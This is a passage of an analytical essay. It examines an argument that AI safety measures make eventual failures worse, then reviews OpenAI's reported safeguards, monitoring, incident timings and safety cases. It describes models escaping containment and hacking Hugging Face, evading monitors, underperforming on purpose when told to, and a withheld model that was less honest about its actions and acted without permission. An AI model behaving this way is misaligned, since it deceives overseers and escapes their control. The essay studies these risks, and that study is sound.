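The comparison premise links safety measures to a more powerful AI, and the getting-worse premise links a more powerful AI to a worse world, so common decency rules the measures out. The argument also needs the certain-failure premise. If some futures contained no failure, they would have no "first failure" to compare, and a safety measure could do good by making those futures more likely.

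There seems to be no published reply to the argument as of October 2026. Most of the criticism is in a few short comments on LessWrong, a web forum where many people who work on AI safety post. One commenter in the thread on the paper asked whether the argument assumes its conclusion. That is partly fair, because anyone who accepts the comparison and getting-worse premises for a safety measure has already accepted nearly all of the case against that measure. But the premises are still useful as a checklist, since some measures satisfy them and others don't.

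### What counts as a failure

Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is about the scale of the worst dam disasters, such as Machhu II. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far below that threshold.

Certainty that an AI failure will happen is harder to defend when the failure has to kill 10,000 people. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argued in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that every security system eventually fails, and the jailbreaks and escapes of recent years support their claim. But it doesn't follow that one of these failures will kill that many people.

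The definition also fits the climber badly. In the same footnote, Cappelen and colleagues define her failure as a fall to the ground that kills her, so a fall from 4 feet that breaks a few bones doesn't count. But withholding the chalk seems right because she would then only break some bones. If she would die either way, falling from 40 feet without chalk or from 80 feet with it, there is much less reason to refuse her.

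Cappelen and colleagues admit that a fall stops getting worse once it is high enough to kill. They answer that AI may have no such limit, because a powerful system could do worse than kill everyone, such as enslaving or torturing people indefinitely. So at the top of the scale, the premise that failure keeps getting worse depends on outcomes much more speculative than an AI disaster that kills many people.

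They say other definitions of failure would work too, but that the choice is delicate. A lower threshold makes failure certain, but if any harmful escape counted, the first failure would already have happened, and they would have to restart the argument from the next one.

### The measures they spare

The argument doesn't apply to all safety measures. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, and locking a door doesn't make burglars stronger. Cappelen and colleagues accept measures like these because the getting-worse and comparison premises don't hold for them. They leave open whether the argument applies to nuclear safety, since one nuclear accident might set off others.

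Aviation is a harder case because maintenance checklists may have helped make flying safe enough for airlines to use larger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh an occasional crash, but that a vehicle carrying millions of people would be more troubling.

Some aircraft will certainly crash, and the checklists may have made the crashes worse, yet in that reply Cappelen and colleagues support the checklists because of what people gain from flying. This concedes a lot, because it means they weigh the loss against the benefit even where failure is certain and safety measures make it worse. They would have to show that the same weighing gives a different result for AI.

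### Optimism and its limits

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply and match each to the premise it rejects.

| Reply | What its supporters hold | Premise it rejects, according to Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Safety can improve faster than the danger grows | Certain failure |
| Mitigation | People can limit the damage when a failure comes | Getting worse |
| Holism | The first failure is only part of what matters | Comparison |

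If safety work makes disasters rarer, the next one comes later, when AI is more powerful and can do more harm. Optimists therefore have to claim that safety will improve fast enough for the expected harm to fall even as the possible harm grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this.

They call one of them bottlenecking. Every safety measure depends at some point on something fallible, such as a person, a regulation or a switch that cuts the power, and there is a practical limit to how reliable these can get.

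If such a limit held the chance of a disaster at 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over a century, 63% over a thousand years and 95% over three thousand. If instead the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would always stay below 2%. Disaster is therefore certain only if the yearly risk stops falling, or falls too slowly. Bottlenecks are a good reason to expect disaster eventually, but over centuries. At 0.1% a year, the risk over the next ten years is about 1%, so somebody choosing safeguards for that period can't treat disaster as certain.

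The "perfection barrier" is the idea that a powerful system must act precisely to be safe but can do damage just by acting at random. Hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the inner tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. The idea is convincing for some kinds of harm, but killing 10,000 people usually takes more than random action, unless someone has already put a hazard, such as a dam above a city, within the system's reach.

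The last reason concerns the hope that AI itself will do the safety work. Stronger AI could build stronger protections, but it could also do more harm, and Cappelen and colleagues expect the balance to shift back and forth, which they call "equilibrium fluctuation". They compare this to Superman and his enemy Lex Luthor both growing stronger. Even if Superman is usually ahead, one lapse is enough for a disaster, and a later lapse causes a bigger one. The likelihood of a lapse depends on how far ahead protection usually is, which they don't estimate.

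### The village, the town and the city

The argument depends mainly on comparing one first failure with another. Cappelen and colleagues themselves describe a case in which that comparison gives the wrong answer. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Nothing can save the town or the city, but somebody could save the village.

| | Deaths in the first attack | Deaths in all attacks |
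|---|---|---|
| Save the village | 30,000 | 430,000 |
| Don't save the village | 2,000 | 432,000 |

Saving the village is fifteen times worse if we count only the first attack, but it saves 2,000 lives overall. Cappelen and colleagues agree that saving it is clearly right.

They class this as an objection to the comparison premise, but it seems to work better as an objection to the getting-worse premise. Saving the village does make the first attack bigger, in line with the comparison premise, but a bigger first attack doesn't necessarily mean a worse world.

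They reply that the AI case is less clear-cut, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters are inevitable. The village's destruction might lead the town to protect itself. With their numbers, letting the village be destroyed would save lives on average if it cut the chance of the attack on the town by more than about 7 percentage points. If it also cut the chance of the attack on the city by the same amount, a cut of half a percentage point in each would be enough.

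If a later catastrophe would kill everyone, even a tiny reduction in its probability could outweigh the deaths from a smaller, earlier disaster. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would save lives on balance, in expectation, if it lowered the chance of 8 billion deaths by more than about 1 in 800,000. Nobody can estimate a probability that finely. An early disaster could also raise the risk by just as much, for example if frightened governments rushed to build powerful AI before their rivals did. So the calculation gives little guidance until someone can show whether an early disaster would raise or lower the risk.

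*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes a hypothetical AI system able to destroy a small city. A safeguard stops it, so nobody sees a need to halt development. Later, a stronger system gets past the same safeguard and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research in time.

The historical evidence that accidents lead to bans is mixed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point to the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and to the effect of accidents on nuclear power. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. The three think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small fix wouldn't have prevented it. Very large accidents are likely to bring a ban but unlikely to happen, and the small ones that are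 likely to happen probably wouldn't bring one.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are also more cautious than the climber argument would suggest. They write that even if preventing an accident means missing a chance of a ban, it doesn't follow that people should let any given accident happen, because preventing it saves lives and may hardly change the chance of a ban. In a later reply to critics, they added that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. In their view, people typically allow an accident in that sense if they are ordinarily expected to help and know that they could have prevented it. A developer who withheld a working safeguard would seem to fit that description. The exchange with critics, which includes Vredenburgh's *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), concerns the companion paper, not the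 climber argument.

Another version of holism is that a serious first failure teaches people more than a mild one, as a broken ankle might teach a climber more than a bruise. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb end worse, it makes every climb end worse. Their answer holds only if climbers learn nothing between climbs, which is the point in dispute. Developers can also learn from failures far less severe than 10,000 deaths, as Anthropic did from OpenAI's break-in, without anyone withholding a safeguard.

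### Measures that stop the climb

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that the main safety measure many people argue for is pausing or halting AI development, referring to the proposals of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI research. Unlike chalk, a halt stops the climber at 4 feet, so the expected height of her first fall is no greater than it would otherwise be, and the comparison premise fails.

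This seems right, and it limits the conclusion more than it refutes the argument. Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone persuaded by them might support banning some kinds of AI research or restricting hardware. Their abstract also limits the claim to "certain" safety measures, although parts of the paper refer to providing AI safety in general.

The effect of slowing AI progress is less simple than the effect of stopping it, because it depends on whether the risk of failure builds up with time or with each advance. Suppose the chance of a failure is 5% each year, whatever the speed of progress, so that the first failure comes after 20 years on average. By then, AI that doubles in power every year will have doubled about 20 times, and AI that doubles every two years will have doubled about 10 times, so slowing down makes the first failure much less severe. But if each doubling brings its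 own 5% chance of failure, because every new capability creates new ways to go wrong, the first failure comes after about 20 doublings at either speed, and slowing down only postpones it.

The real situation probably combines the two. A slowdown also gives people time to improve safeguards, which could lower the chance of failure at each step. Under the climber argument, better safeguards would count against the slowdown if they let AI climb higher before falling, which is an odd objection.

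Pausing AI development may not be feasible either. Dung and Mai think, for example, that never building anything more capable than the AI of 2010 would not work as a safety plan, because the benefits of stronger systems are so great that many developers would keep building them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne see the same difficulty with a ban, which would need worldwide agreement among competitors who each gain by continuing.

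If developers won't stop, the case for withholding safeguards depends on what happens after an early failure. One LessWrong commenter accepted that the argument counts against his own alignment methods, but observed that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method. If so, safeguards may have little effect on how fast AI develops. They would still delay the first failure, and AI would be more powerful by then, as the argument claims. But if developers would also carry on after a disaster, withholding a safeguard would add an early disaster without preventing the later one.

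An early disaster may still be easier to act on than a late one, because people come to depend on AI as it spreads through the economy, which makes it harder to remove. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call this a point-of-no-return problem. It somewhat supports the idea that a warning is worth more while AI is weak, but it is equally a reason to act on the smaller warnings already available.

### Handles

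Mitigation means limiting the damage of a failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral against a virus that an AI system is about to spread. They doubt that it can do much against the largest disasters, because the people and switches it relies on are as fallible as those that prevention relies on, and because undoing harm is harder than causing it. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing a rock into a pond, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine control, and some harms, such as deaths, can't be undone at all.

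Another argument is that mitigation could make matters worse by changing when failures happen. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure. A failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15, the average damage is (25 + 225) ÷ 2, or 125. The average date is still year 10, but the late failure adds more damage than the early one avoids.

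The effect occurs wherever damage grows at an accelerating rate, but it is easy to overstate. In this example, mitigation that directly reduced damage by more than a fifth would outweigh the effect of the spread in timing. Cappelen and colleagues don't explain why mitigation should spread the timing so widely, or why it should directly reduce damage by less than a fifth.

Instead of using chalk, someone could fix handles to the rock. The handles make climbing easier and safer, and if the climber falls, she can grab them to slow herself down. Cappelen and colleagues concede that climbing with handles could be a great idea, because the impact may be less severe even though she falls from higher up.

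Whether the handles help the climber depends on how much they slow her fall. The energy of a fall is proportional to its height, so if she would fall from 3 m without handles and from 12 m with them, they must absorb more than three-quarters of the energy to leave her better off. Handles also make a fall less likely, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that she is certain to fall.

Armour on a levee can limit the damage when water flows over the top, and some AI safeguards can also limit the harm from a failure. Monitoring that spots an attack in progress can help staff stop it before it does harm, or cut it short afterwards, if they act on the alarm. Developers can also design a system so that they can switch it off quickly everywhere.

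Refusal training is closer to chalk. It makes a harmful answer less likely, but it does nothing to limit what the model says once a user gets past it. Isolation is harder to classify because it can be a handle for one kind of failure and chalk for another. Cappelen and colleagues list containment among the mitigation strategies, and a sealed test environment does limit the harm that a badly behaved model can do. But in July 2026, OpenAI's isolation also made it seem safe to run models with their filters off, and it did nothing to slow the agents once they were out.

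So the concession turns a general argument against safety into a question of whether each measure, or combination of measures, reduces the harm of a failure by more than it adds by letting AI grow. Cappelen and colleagues' objections to mitigation should also apply to handles, since a handle can come loose, but they don't press those objections here.

### Certain failure and the value of a levee

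Any levee kept long enough will face a flood it can't hold, but that alone isn't a reason not to build levees. The levee in the earlier example makes floods ten times rarer and five times worse, so it halves the average yearly loss. Someone who compared only the first flood with the levee to the first flood without it would miss this and reject the levee.

AI safeguards could raise the average toll of disasters. A safeguard that made disasters ten times rarer but a hundred times deadlier would raise it tenfold. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest that safety work could make the final disaster come sooner, because AI that seems safe attracts more money, which speeds up development. This would be like a levee that made floods both bigger and more frequent. The possibility deserves attention, but they present it only as one scenario and give no evidence of how large the effect is.

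The levee arithmetic assumes that people recover and rebuild after each failure, so it can't give an average yearly loss for a disaster that nobody survives. Failure in Cappelen and colleagues' sense doesn't have to be that final, however. Even the illustrative pessimist in *AI Survival Stories* puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 66%, which leaves about a one-in-three chance that humanity survives for thousands of years.

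When a failure would be final, delaying it matters a great deal. If the yearly chance of extinction stays at 1 in 100, the average wait is 100 years, and at 1 in 1,000 it is 1,000 years. A safeguard that lowers the risk this much gives people another 900 years on average, even though extinction is eventually certain either way. Withholding the safeguard makes sense only if doing so leads to a smaller disaster that people survive and that prevents the larger one. That depends on whether the smaller disaster would stop AI development, which is very uncertain given the record of past accidents.

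The years between failures also bring benefits. The Sny Island levees, for example, prevent far more damage than they cause, though they leave some homes worse off. Cappelen and colleagues think it would be dangerous to rely on AI's benefits in this way, since a system that could cure cancer could also create a terrible virus. But their own argument depends on expected values of harms that are just as uncertain, and it's hard to see why uncertainty should rule out counting the benefits but not the harms.

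The argument is strongest when most of the danger exists because of the protection. The Natomas levee led to new building on the floodplain. A levee in downtown Sacramento, by contrast, protects people who were already there. An AI safeguard is more like the Natomas levee if developers would not have released the model without it, and more like the downtown levee if they would have released it anyway.

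## What AI developers now say about safeguards failing

People outside an AI company need to know how bad a failure would be to judge whether a safeguard makes it worse. Developers publish two main kinds of document that could show this. A system card describes one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out a company's policy for judging and limiting severe risks from all its models. OpenAI has also issued separate statements since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, many about GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September.

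OpenAI's descriptions of its safeguards include rates, overall verdicts, reports of what a model can do without its usual limits, and plans for responding to a failure.

| Statement | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests | How much harm the other 8.5% could do |
| Verdict | Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | How much risk is left, and whether failures would be rare or mild |
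| Test without the usual limits | Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the computer | How many people this could affect, how soon and for how long |
| Response plan | Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order | How long it takes someone to give the order |

### Refusal rates

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before Astra's release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that use jailbreaks to get help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. The share of requests that got past the model's refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8.

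By the break-even rule for levees, the expected harm from each attempt falls only if a successful jailbreak of Astra does less than 4.8 times as much harm as one of Sol. It might do more, because Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for hacking, one level above "High". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could open new routes. OpenAI doesn't estimate the difference in harm, which would be hard to do.

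The 8.5% is also a share of requests, and the share of attackers who succeed could be higher or lower. Separate filters also screen requests, so fewer get through, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting past them at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each refusal and OpenAI makes the model stricter with accounts it considers risky.

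In adversarial distillation, someone trains a model on another model's output, without permission, to copy its abilities. The original model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, 54.0% of the time on average, and from the later GPT-6.2 Astra, with updated safeguards, 0.2% of the time.

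That is a large improvement, but it also means that the defence in the model released in September failed against these attacks more than half the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, describes Astra as much more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol but doesn't mention the extraction of reasoning, and a refusal rate covers only the attacks that were tested.

OpenAI also counts how often its monitors flag a model. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI admits in the same overview that Astra is harder to monitor. Astra has more control over the reasoning it writes down and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, the monitors didn't notice, and they sometimes missed certain kinds of sabotage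 that testers told it to carry out.

If the flags in the simulation came partly from reading the model's reasoning, some of the drop may have occurred because less was visible to the monitors. OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than Sol. Both explanations could be true, and the number of flags can't show how much of the drop each accounts for.

### Verdicts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. For a model that reaches the Critical level, the rule also applies during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met the standard.

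Kaplan and Garrick wanted analysts to keep probability and consequence separate, but a verdict like this one combines them. The wording would be the same whether severe harm was very unlikely or fairly likely but limited in scale.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion policy written to meet California and European Union law, is a little more specific. It commits OpenAI to considering both the scale and the probability of harm when deciding whether to accept residual risk. Severe harm includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident to which a model materially contributes. The section on accepting risk doesn't specify what probability of such harm OpenAI would accept.

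OpenAI also sorts models into three tiers for each of the main dangers. The top tier for hacking uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold. The tiers describe what a model can do regardless of its safeguards, much as a dam's hazard potential ignores the dam's condition. But unlike a dam's class, which depends on the people and property below it, the tiers cover only the model's abilities and not who would be harmed.

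Under its tier rules, OpenAI may treat a model as having reached a higher tier if it can't rule that out. It also treats any single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools may bring out more.

Other rules depend on a single word. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A model reaches the second tier for this risk if it can "reliably" evade detection by several methods, including monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when told to. The difference between "sometimes" and "reliably" could decide the tier, and the framework gives no number for either. OpenAI calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory.

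The company also promises to write down why it considers a model's risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make it unacceptable. That list of conditions would serve much the same purpose as a levee's design event. Neither of the two September statements on Astra includes such a list, though the decline in monitoring would be an obvious entry.

A verdict can stop a release, as it did in late September, when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the new model was less honest with users about what it had done and more willing to go ahead without permission. It sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

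OpenAI gave up a product over this, which is decent evidence that its reviews aren't a formality. But much of the public case for releasing Astra, like the case against GPT-6.1 Astra, consists of comparisons with the previous model. Those comparisons, like the refusal rates, don't account for how much more harm the newer model could do.

### Tests without the usual limits

Engineers draw a dam's inundation map by assuming the dam has failed. The nearest AI equivalent is a test of what a model does when some or all of its safeguards are turned off.

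OpenAI first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a set of known security flaws that the model has to turn into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. The company worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Astra took control far more often than Sol and needed much less output to do it. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

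Human experts then set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI tested Astra on the V8 flaws with the wider access offered through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems. The ordinary product has tighter limits. Someone who got past those limits, or stole an approved user's account, would have roughly the abilities measured in those tests.

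OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack on its own initiative. It took the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, and planted tempting targets in the security systems around them. Without its production safeguards, Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In at least one version of the test, the safeguards were running but could only observe.

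Zero attempts is a good result, but how much it shows depends on the number of tests, which the announcement doesn't give. If OpenAI ran 100 tests and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If it ran 1,000, the limit would be about 0.3%. OpenAI designed the test after the July incident and trained Astra with that incident in mind, so the result is better evidence about a repeat of that failure than about new kinds of failure. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

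These tests are more useful than a refusal rate for judging loss given failure, but less complete than an inundation map, which shows where the water will go and when. The tests show that Astra can break into a browser, but not how many computers an attacker could reach before anyone noticed, or how long the browser's makers would take to fix the flaw and distribute the fix. OpenAI says it is reporting the two new V8 flaws to the software's maintainers, which is the first step toward fixing them.

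### How quickly OpenAI can respond

OpenAI has published some timings for its own research, where it controls the computers. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a replay of the July incident with OpenAI's expanded monitoring switched on. It also covers an incident in September, when a model in training used a faulty network setting to reach the internet.

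| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| July replay: from the agents' escape to an alert | About 30 minutes |
| July replay: from the alert to the break-in at Hugging Face | More than 30 hours |
| September: from the escape to an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| September: from the alert to a person starting a review | 3 minutes |
| From an order to stop to the end of the model's output | Within 35 seconds |

Thirty hours, which would be a long warning for a flood, is how long those particular agents took to reach Hugging Face. Faster agents, or agents with an easier target, would have left less time. The September figures are better evidence because OpenAI had not studied that escape in advance. But the alert came after the model had reached the internet, so it could limit the harm but not prevent the escape.

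The monitoring has several stages. Probes check a model's internal activity for warning patterns, other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and finally AI agents can read the whole transcript. The probes may help when a model writes down less of its reasoning, because they don't depend on what it writes.

The 35 seconds comes from a "control room" that OpenAI built into the systems that run its models, so no research team has to make its own off switch. Those 35 seconds are the shortest step and the easiest to engineer. The delay in June happened because people let the tests continue after an alert.

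OpenAI's proposed remedy would not have changed that decision. The company recommends that a training run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Such a pause helps when nobody is watching, but somebody was watching in June.

The company did react more strongly in September. It stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, whereas in July it had restarted its hacking tests two days after agents took over a shared service.

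For customers, the monitor can stop a task when Astra appears to be doing something its user didn't authorise. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, the user can then review the action and let it continue. For software that connects to the model directly, the task ends. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. After several false alarms, a user may approve an unauthorised action without reading it.

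OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarises its incident response plan for larger failures. OpenAI may learn of an incident from its monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe it is, contain it, look for the cause and decide whether the law requires a report.

A dam's emergency action plan specifies who calls whom at each level of danger. OpenAI's summary of its plan mentions severity but lists no levels or time limits, and it doesn't describe how the company would warn likely victims. It says only that staff consider whether outreach beyond the legal reports is advisable. The full plan may be more detailed, but an organisation in Hugging Face's position couldn't tell from the summary when OpenAI would call.

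### Harm that spreads or can't be undone

An off switch works only on models the developer runs. OpenAI's main worry about distillation is that an attacker could copy Astra's hacking ability into another model and run that model without the safeguards. It would answer requests that Astra refuses, and OpenAI could not turn it off.

The success rate of attacks that tried to recover hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% to 0.2%, but a second model can still learn from the answers that every customer is allowed to see. OpenAI notes that a model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defence may pick up skills that also work for attack. The company has been studying how much more ability the second model gains when it also learns from the hidden reasoning.

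Other harms are permanent for simpler reasons. Nobody can recall instructions that a user has already copied, or undo a death. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk in advance is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". Some of the harms it tracks would therefore happen too fast for any alarm, and others could not be repaired afterwards. A response plan can do little about either, so the size of the loss matters more for these dangers than for most. OpenAI describes that size mainly through its tiers and its 50-death threshold.

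OpenAI does plan for one kind of recovery inside the company. Developers often use one model to write training material for another, or to grade its work, so a fault can pass from model to model. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model and, where necessary, remove its effects.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry introduced the first formal ones in 1965. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

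The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of what the guidelines include:

- Remove chances to cheat from training tasks, and penalise models that exploit them.
- Keep the automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its plans.
- Track whether models realise that they are in a test, and set a level at which this blocks further work.
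- Store transcripts where nobody, including an agent, can alter them later.
- Attack the test environments with the company's own models, and close any gaps they find.

Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. OpenAI also suggests counting a run's safety record in the managers' performance reviews. These proposals directly address several of the July failures.

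The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model by the company's staff or its release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers all three stages and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out.

OpenAI's November post also says that if one layer of protection fails, others "help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us". As Dung and Mai argued, this depends on the layers failing separately. Monitoring backs up a model's good behaviour only if the monitors can detect bad behaviour. A model that gets better at hiding its reasoning weakens both the monitoring and the tests of its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that effective monitoring depends on detecting bad behaviour, and says it measures monitors'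 ability to do this during training and before release.

Some safety engineers have a more basic criticism of AI safety cases in general. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) found that AI researchers' work on safety cases uses the term but leaves out much of the safety engineering method. Most of this work assesses whether a finished model is safe to release, relying mainly on tests that found nothing wrong.

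Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. Testers fire birds into engine parts, but an engine is safe to fly because of decisions its designers made from the start. They argue that a safety case should likewise begin when development does and continue until the system goes out of use. They also criticise a published example that uses test results to claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without arguing why those results are enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a document confirms what the company had already decided. Older industries have the same problem, as shown by the reviews done on paper at Oroville Dam, which repeatedly missed the weak hillside.

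An engine's designers know what each part does, but the people who train a large model often can't explain why it behaves as it does, so they have to rely more on testing. OpenAI similarly says that each new level of ability brings complexity that makes AI harder to argue about than aviation or nuclear power. Greenblatt has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of building safety cases. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is mostly a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

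OpenAI's September guidelines cover training but leave out release, which is almost the opposite of the gap Feakins and colleagues complained about. How a failure would affect people outside the company depends mostly on release.

### How outsiders rate the companies

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, used 65 criteria to compare twelve developers' safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

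The most relevant criteria concern the level of risk a company will tolerate. Stelling and colleagues wanted each framework to state that level as a probability and severity of harm, and to pair warning signs with protections. For example, once a model shows a given level of hacking skill, its filters would have to stop a given share of attacks, and the company would have to explain why that keeps the remaining risk below the stated level. Every company scored under 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable definition.

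Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They also tended to promise to develop protections for future models instead of specifying them, and several measured their risk relative to competitors' risk. If every company does that, standards can fall across the industry without any company appearing to fall behind.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' written frameworks, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good. Their criteria follow a scheme by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos was one of the graders. Stelling and colleagues also say that low marks may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks have changed since then. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI considered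 its own rules outdated and was rewriting them.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

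Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the access equal to an employee's that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to undermine the company's safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. This work bears on how likely a failure is or how soon someone would notice it, but it doesn't measure how much harm an unnoticed failure would do.

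### Legal duties and a proposed limit

The EU's AI Act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation.

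That rule may encourage vague promises, because a company that commits to less has fewer commitments it can violate. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, a thousandth of the $1 billion in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm.

The laws seem to have made OpenAI explain more of its process. Under the framework it wrote to comply with them, OpenAI won't release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds protections, and it reports serious safety incidents to the authorities where the law requires. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. Dam regulators give owners less discretion, because a dam's class largely determines the flood it must withstand.

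On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The limits would apply until developers have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. The first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. To set a common scale, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text.

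Limiting a model's abilities would work somewhat like keeping a reservoir low until engineers trust the dam. Better refusals and faster alarms make a failure rarer or shorter, whereas a limit on ability reduces the harm a failure could do. Competitors would also need to agree to the limit. OpenAI says it lost ground to them when it paused in September, and gives that as a reason for common standards.

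## What a statement of residual AI risk should say about failure

Suppose that two AI systems each have a 1% chance a year of causing a loss above $10 million. Losses above that line average $12 million for System A and $500 million for System B, which works out to an average of $120,000 a year for A and $5 million a year for B. A developer who published only the 1% would describe both systems identically. A refusal rate such as Astra's 91.5% leaves out even more, because it doesn't include any loss figure.

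### What bank regulators learned about rare losses

For two decades, bank regulators relied on a measure with the same gap. Value at risk is the loss that a bank has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding over a chosen period. With a probability of 1% and a period of one year, Systems A and B both have a value at risk of $10 million. The Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019) defines expected shortfall as the average of the losses beyond that point. Expected shortfall is $12 million for A and $500 million for B.

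The Basel Committee sets standards for bank supervisors in many countries. Since 1996 it has wanted banks to hold capital, meaning their own money, against changes in the prices of what they trade. In the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned out to hold too little of this capital. The committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) faulted value at risk for missing tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, and for encouraging banks to take on that risk.

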